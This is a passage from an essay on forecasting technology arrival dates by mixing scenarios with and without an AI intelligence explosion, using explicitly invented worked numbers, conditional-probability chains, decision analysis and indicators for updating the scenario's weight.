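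Economic forecasts can be just as easy to misread. In *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, a 2025 article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Wynne and Derr draw several paths for American output per person up to 2050, including one in which scarcity ends and one in which humans go extinct. They see little evidence for putting much weight on either, and think it more reasonable to expect AI to add 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade. This would leave output per person about 3% higher than otherwise.

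The 0.3 points come from the bottom of a range by economists at Goldman Sachs, whose median was 1.5 points and whose highest figure was 3. Ten years at the median rate would raise output by about 16%, and ten years at the highest would raise it by about 34%. The 0.3 figure describes one fairly ordinary future and is not an average that allows for a small chance of an explosion. Wynne and Derr give no probability for the extreme futures.

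### A worked mixture

A forecaster estimating when a research-dependent technology will arrive needs to give the scenario a deadline, because an intelligence explosion in 2055 can't bring anything forward to 2040. The scenario also needs a definition, though Chan and colleagues admit that a precise one is tricky. Here it means that by 2035, AI has made progress within one year that would have taken at least three years at the recent pace, and that the gains have reached the technology's own field.

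Forecasters working under that scenario can start by imagining the AI workforce. Forethought cites a rough estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold improvement in software might allow 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. On that estimate, a company that started with 30,000 expert-level AI researchers would have 30 million superhuman ones. The forecaster can then estimate how much time such a workforce would save in each stage left before the technology works.

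The chance of the technology by a given date is:

chance = w × (chance with an explosion) + (1 − w) × (chance without one)

The weight *w* is the probability of the scenario. The figures below are invented, and the medians are calculated by assuming that the chance rises steadily between the dates shown.

| Forecast | By 2040 | By 2050 | By 2060 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without an explosion | 20% | 35% | 50% | 2060 |
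| With an explosion | 70% | 85% | 90% | Before 2040 |
| Mixture, 10% weight | 25% | 40% | 54% | 2057 |
| Mixture, 20% weight | 30% | 45% | 58% | 2054 |
| Mixture, 50% weight | 45% | 60% | 70% | 2043 |

Giving the explosion scenario a weight of 20% moves the median only from 2060 to about 2054, but it raises the chance of arrival by 2040 from 20% to 30%. The scenario contributes 14 of those 30 percentage points (0.2 × 70%). At a weight of 50%, the median falls to about 2043.

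The more the two forecasts differ, the more the weight matters. By 2040 they are 50 points apart, so each extra 10 points of weight on the explosion scenario adds 5 points to the overall chance. The weight would matter less for a technology with the same baseline whose remaining work is mostly long trials, licensing and construction, because an explosion would help only a little.

| Forecast | By 2040 | By 2050 | By 2060 | Median |
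|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without an explosion | 20% | 35% | 50% | 2060 |
| With an explosion | 23% | 42% | 60% | 2054 |
| Mixture, 20% weight | 21% | 36% | 52% | 2059 |
| Mixture, 50% weight | 22% | 39% | 55% | 2057 |

Two people who disagree completely about self-improving AI could still give nearly the same forecast for this technology. They would learn more by studying how long the trials and construction take than by arguing about how much weight to give the scenario.

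Forecasters should average the probabilities, not the dates. Suppose emulation would almost certainly arrive between 2035 and 2040 with an explosion, and between 2055 and 2065 without one. At equal weights, averaging the middle dates gives about 2049, which falls outside both ranges. The two separate ranges would be more useful to a planner.

Publishing both forecasts alongside the mixture also lets readers substitute their own weight. A forecaster who can't choose between weights of 10% and 50% could say that the chance of the first technology by 2040 is between 25% and 45%.

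### Where the weight comes from

The 20% weight can come from multiplying probabilities along the chain that leads from automated research to the technology. These are invented too:

- AI takes over nearly all AI R&D in time for an explosion by 2035: 60%.
- If it does, three years of AI progress fit into one: 60%.
- If both happen, the gains reach the technology's field: 55%.

The product, 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.55, is about 0.2. The second 0.6 matches Forethought's estimate. That estimate doesn't account for a deliberate slowdown, so a forecaster who expects one should use a lower figure.

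The chain leaves out whether experiments, factories and regulators would keep up. That question belongs in the forecast for the explosion scenario, where possible delays are one reason the chance by 2040 is 70% instead of nearly 100%. Including these delays in the weight as well would count them twice.

Each probability after the first has to assume that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI research is equally likely to be easy or hard to automate and improve. If it is easy, each of the three steps has a 90% chance, and if it is hard, each has a 20% chance. Overall, each step then has a 55% chance, and all three together have a 37% chance. Multiplying the three 55% chances would give only 17%, because it ignores that the steps tend to succeed or fail together. Once the first step has happened, research is probably easy, so the second has a 77% chance.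 If that happens too, the third has an 87% chance.

Dividing the chain into more steps makes this mistake worse. Ten steps at 80% each multiply to only 11%, which may just show that the forecaster didn't raise the later odds enough. An earlier step can also make a later one less likely, since a very fast explosion might frighten governments into stopping it. Even a careful model can leave out links between steps. Sandberg notes that his model treats energy efficiency and computing power as unrelated, although great success in one would probably come with great success in the other.

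Even if one chain gets a low weight, AI could speed up technological progress in other ways. The software loop is the classic route to an intelligence explosion, but *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes two other kinds. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts a century of progress in a decade, which doesn't require the software loop. AI might also take over research and speed it up considerably without an explosion. That outcome has a 24% chance (0.6 × 0.4) in the invented chain, and treating it as baseline progress would make the forecast too late.

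| What happens | Chance | By 2040 | By 2050 | By 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An explosion reaches the field | 20% | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| AI takes over AI research without an explosion | 24% | 35% | 55% | 70% |
| AI doesn't take over the research, or an explosion stays narrow | 56% | 20% | 35% | 50% |
| Mixture | | 34% | 50% | 63% |

The explosion alone brought the median forward from 2060 to about 2054. Adding the middle case brings it forward to about 2050.

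Forecasters can also make a date too early by counting the same AI progress twice. In 2023, a report for the Wellcome Trust put the cost of checking a complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain by hand at $7 billion to $21 billion. Google has since released PATHFINDER, an AI tool that cuts this checking about 80-fold, which would lower the cost to roughly $90 million to $260 million. Schons already expects software to do nearly all of the checking within a few years, so anyone who moved his dates earlier because AI will automate the checking would be counting that automation twice.

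The baseline may already include some chance of an explosion. Suppose the forecaster's original 20% by 2040 implicitly gave the scenario a 10% weight. The chance without an explosion would then be only about 14.4%, because 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 14.4% is about 20%. Raising the weight to 20% should bring the total to about 26%, not the 30% that results from treating the original 20% as the chance without an explosion. Forecasters can easily miss this overlap when the baseline comes from a survey, because some respondents will have had fast AI progress in mind.

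The right weight depends on the technology. The chance that the gains reach a field might be 90% for algorithms and 30% for a field with scarce data and slow experiments. With the first two links unchanged, the weights would be about 32% and 11%.

A forecast for a group of technologies also has to account for the chance that one explosion could bring several forward together. If two technologies each had a 30% chance of arriving by 2040, as in the first worked example, and were independent, the chance that both arrive by then would be 9%. If the same explosion would speed up both, the chance is about 13% (0.2 × 0.7² + 0.8 × 0.2²). A plan that needs both technologies is therefore more likely to succeed than a forecaster would estimate by multiplying the separate forecasts.

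### Small chances and large decisions

A forecast should weight the scenario according to the evidence. A decision also depends on the stakes, so an unlikely outcome can matter more than the most likely one. Suppose there were a 2% chance that output per person in 2050 would be 100 times what it would be on the ordinary path. The median forecast would hardly change, but the average would nearly triple (0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 100 = 2.98).

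People who want governments to prepare now often reason this way. Chan and colleagues accept that an explosion is uncertain, but think the high stakes and the short time to react justify urgent preparation. For example, a drug regulator might spend $100 million preparing to review ten times as many applications. If this would be worth $5 billion in an explosion and nothing otherwise, the spending pays for itself on average at any weight above 2%.

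The objection to this reasoning is that it lets speculation determine the decision. If someone claimed that the regulator's preparation was worth $5 trillion, it would break even at a weight of 0.002%. Nobody can distinguish a 0.002% chance from one ten times smaller, so the decision would depend on how large a benefit someone had imagined. Preparation can also do harm. Chan and colleagues warn that poorly designed controls could let a government hold back every AI company except the one it favours.

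This objection is strong when a forecaster multiplies a tiny probability by a guess at an enormous effect. It is much weaker at weights of 10% or 20%, where the forecaster can point to evidence for each step and the scenario would still have a real chance of happening even if the weight were far off. For weights in between, it helps to ask whether the best choice differs between the scenarios, whether the decision can wait, and whether anyone could reverse it.

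The weight a forecaster gives the scenario often doesn't change the decision. A power company that needs a new plant by 2032 can't wait for fusion, because even far better AI would probably not deliver a commercial fusion plant within ten years. The company should build the same plant whether it gives the scenario a weight of 5% or 50%. But if it needs the plant to make money until 2060, cheap competition after 2040 could affect how much it should spend.

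Whether to fund brain emulation does depend on the scenario. Carboncopies, a group that promotes emulation, presents the research as a hedge, arguing that building ever larger computing clusters may not lead to AGI at an affordable cost and that AI developers may then need insights from the human brain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* expects AGI to come first and calls emulation research a poor way to reduce the risks from it. It argues that even $1 billion, which is 10 to 50 times the field's annual funding, would do little to shorten the wait for emulation once AGI existed. The two recommendations assume different scenarios, so a funder needs some estimate of the odds to choose between them.

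Some work can wait until AI is able to speed it up. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of people searching for new drugs without AI. If AI soon makes the search much faster, its results will far exceed theirs, and extra spending now will matter only until then. But at a weight of 20%, there is an 80% chance that the explosion won't come in time. That is a good reason to keep looking for drugs, though perhaps not to start a search that would produce results only after twenty years.

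Other work has to start early because AI can't shorten it much. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that treaties and new institutions can take years to negotiate, and that officials need time to learn enough to make good decisions. Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will be ahead, because a country that had already won would have no incentive to share. Before then, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed fifth of the power and resources after superintelligence to a one-in-five chance of controlling everything.

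Because the scenario may not happen, people should be more cautious about acting on it in ways they can't reverse. Someone who stops saving for retirement because AI might make everyone rich will have trouble making up the lost years if it doesn't. An emergency plan costs little and can go unused. Chan and colleagues suggest preparing measures in advance and activating them as evidence appears, which suits a forecaster who may soon give the scenario more or less weight. Irreversible choices can also arise within the scenario. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a temporary agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System, which would leave time to decide how to govern space before anyone claimed it.

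### What should change the weight

A forecaster can decide in advance how much a measurement should matter. Suppose the weight is 20% and the question is whether the Epoch Capabilities Index will rise by more than 20 points in 2028, compared with its recent 14 a year. The forecaster might give this a 60% chance if an explosion is coming by 2035 and a 20% chance if it isn't. These figures are invented as well. A rise that large would then be three times as likely in the explosion scenario:

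new odds = old odds × 3 = (20 ÷ 80) × 3 = 0.75

Odds of 0.75 to 1 give a weight of about 43%. If the index didn't rise that fast, the weight would fall to about 11%, because the chance of no such rise was 40% with an explosion coming and 80% without one. In the first worked example, the chance of the technology by 2040 would become 41% with the fast rise and 26% without it. Choosing the numbers beforehand makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

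| What to measure | Would raise the weight | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Time for AI software to double in efficiency with compute held fixed | Doublings keep getting shorter for a year or more | Doublings get longer even as AI does more of the research |
| Extra research effort from each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | Stays above the threshold of roughly 15% | Stays well below it as models improve |
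| Research that AI runs without human direction, including the choice of what to try | Grows from almost nothing while progress speeds up | Stops growing, or grows without faster progress |
| Whether improvements from small experiments work in large training runs | Most of them do | Many important ones appear only at full scale |
| Time between one generation of AI researchers and the next | Falls from months to weeks | Stays at several months |
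| AI's progress in fields with slow feedback, such as biology | Keeps pace with mathematics and coding | Falls further behind |
| Limits on AI development | Companies ignore or abandon them | Governments verify and enforce them at every leading company |

Software's doubling time is the most direct sign of a self-sustaining loop. The amount of research AI does is weaker evidence on its own. Progress in biology bears on whether an explosion would reach other fields at all, so it should change the scenario's weight much more in a forecast for a medicine than in one for an algorithm.

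AI companies hold most of these measurements. Chan and colleagues say that current reporting laws either don't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI in research or don't specify what to report, and that the figures companies publish voluntarily are incomplete. Until reporting improves, a lack of public evidence for an explosion should lower the scenario's weight only a little, because outsiders might not see the early signs.

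Faster drug trials, shorter licensing times and cheaper robots should mostly change the forecasts within each scenario, not how much weight each scenario gets. A law that halved the time needed to license a fusion plant could get the plant built sooner with or without an explosion. But it might save more years in the explosion scenario if better AI had already finished the design and the company was only waiting for permission to build.
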